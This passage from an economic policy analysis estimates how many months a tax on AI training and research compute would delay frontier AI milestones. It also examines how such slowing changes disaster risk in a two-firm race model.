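The tax's effect also depends on the source of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models two kinds of danger. Fudenberg and Koh include only the kind that builds up over time, which Gan calls state hazard. If all the danger came from new steps in capability instead, slowing development by a fifth would cut the danger per year by a fifth. If safety progress slowed equally, the hazard and both cutoffs would fall in the same proportion, and the tax would be neutral again.

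### How many months a tax buys

How long a delay lasts depends on how quickly developers can make up for the missing compute. Better algorithms let them reach the same capability with less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *E* each year and budgets are fixed, a developer reaches each level late by

$$12\times\frac{\ln k}{\ln E}\ \text{months}$$

The 1.9 months calculated earlier for compute that doubles every six months comes from the same formula, with *E* = 4.

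Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a 25 percent tax causes a delay of 1.5 months, and a 100 percent tax causes one of 4.6 months.

That estimate is very uncertain. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of extra compute, Ho and colleagues had to know how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same. They measured this in three families of Llama models and got different results, so their range for *E* runs from 1 to 50. If *E* is 50, a 25 percent tax causes a delay of only three weeks. If it is 1, algorithms don't improve, so a developer with a fixed budget never makes up the loss. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate of *E* was 9, which implies a delay of 1.2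 months.

The formula also assumes that an algorithm helps equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help more in larger training runs. In an invented example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. If that gain grows steadily with scale, a developer that loses a fifth of its compute also loses about 2.5 percent of the method's benefit. This lengthens the delay from 1.5 to about 1.7 months. Several such methods would lengthen it further.

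Rising budgets have a larger effect in the opposite direction. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. If training compute also quadruples each year, a developer's effective compute grows 24-fold, and the delays shrink to 0.8 and 2.6 months.

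However, total spending on compute may be a poor guide to the size of training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

Faster progress would also shorten the delay. The testing organisation METR studied research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If algorithmic progress also doubled its pace, *E* would be 36 and a 25 percent tax would cause a delay of about three weeks. Outsiders can't easily check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the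 evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Taxing experiments

The analysis so far has assumed that the tax reduces only the compute used to train finished models. Such a tax causes a single delay, after which capability grows as fast as before. But developers also need compute to find better algorithms, because researchers test many ideas by training models with them. A tax that covers these experiments leaves less compute for them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. A tax on experiments could therefore reduce the rate of growth as well as the level of capability.

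Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how much:

$$\text{software progress}\ \propto\ \text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work by AI systems. With labour and budgets fixed, a 25 percent tax cuts research compute by 20 percent and slows software progress by about 10 percent, so a sixfold annual gain becomes roughly fivefold. A milestone that was *T* years away now arrives after

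$$k^{0.45}\left(T+\frac{\ln k}{\ln E}\right)\ \text{years}$$

The table shows how long the tax delays a milestone that is one year away, starting from sixfold annual gains. The rows with rising budgets assume that spending on training quadruples each year with or without the tax.

| Compute affected by the tax | Budgets | 25 percent tax | 100 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | Fixed | 1.5 months | 4.6 months |
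| Final training | Quadruple each year | 0.8 months | 2.6 months |
| Final training and experiments | Fixed | 2.9 months | 10.7 months |
| Final training and experiments | Quadruple each year | 1.6 months | 5.2 months |

When the tax affects experiments, it delays distant milestones more than near ones. With fixed budgets, a 25 percent tax delays a milestone two years away by 4.2 months. The delays would be longer if these figures included one feedback, which is that slower progress postpones the better AI systems that would have sped up later research. The figures also assume that developers don't take compute from customers to protect their experiments. Labs do this in Gan's model, and if developers did the same, much of the delay in the last two rows could disappear.

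Researchers disagree about how much experiments depend on compute. METR attributes 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that much of the credit belongs to extra compute, which a company has a strong incentive to buy when its researchers become more productive. Accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share to less than half, which Tadepalli considers a reason to prefer regulations that restrict research compute.

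For comparison, Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied this rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with the previous model. Even if the tax did not affect developers' experiments, a 100 percent tax with fixed budgets would therefore cause about as much delay as the 60-day wait, and a 25 percent tax slightly more than the 14-day wait. The comparison is rough because the takeoff model includes feedback from AI research that the tax formula leaves out.

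None of these delays is as long as the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, although a 100 percent tax that also slowed experiments would come close if budgets stayed fixed. Even a year or two might be too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

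The distinction between a single delay and slower growth also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's race. If experiments become more expensive, the maximum speed falls, which lowers the cutoffs for racing and pacing. A tax on final training alone lowers both firms' capabilities once and leaves the cutoffs unchanged, but it can still change what the firms do. In the pacing pattern, level firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, while those far above it keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting. With a hazard of 0.8 in the earlier example, they pause only if they are within 0.05 of the threshold. A small drop in capability could bring them into that range.

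### The same choices with a different risk

Suppose two firms race at full speed both before and after the tax. Both start at the safety threshold, and the hazard is twice the amount by which their capability exceeds it. With the earlier values for profits and discounting, in every case below racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The table gives the probability of a disaster before the firms gain one point of capability over their untaxed starting level.

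| Speed of safety progress | No tax | Speed cut by a fifth | Single loss of 0.1 points of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 37.4% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.1% | 60.8% | 53.3% |

As in Gan's model, slower firms face less danger at each level of capability, but for longer. If the maximum speed is *m*, the cumulative hazard is

$$\frac{m-g}{m^2}$$

A cut in speed from 1 to 0.8 lowers the probability of a disaster on the way to the same capability only if *g*, the rate of safety progress, is above 0.44. If *g* is lower than that, the tax raises the probability. A one-time loss of capability reduces the danger in both rows, because the threshold rises while the firms recover and their speed afterwards is the same as before. If safety made no progress, the loss would have no effect on the probability.

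The speed of safety progress determines whether slower growth helps or harms these firms, but as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.
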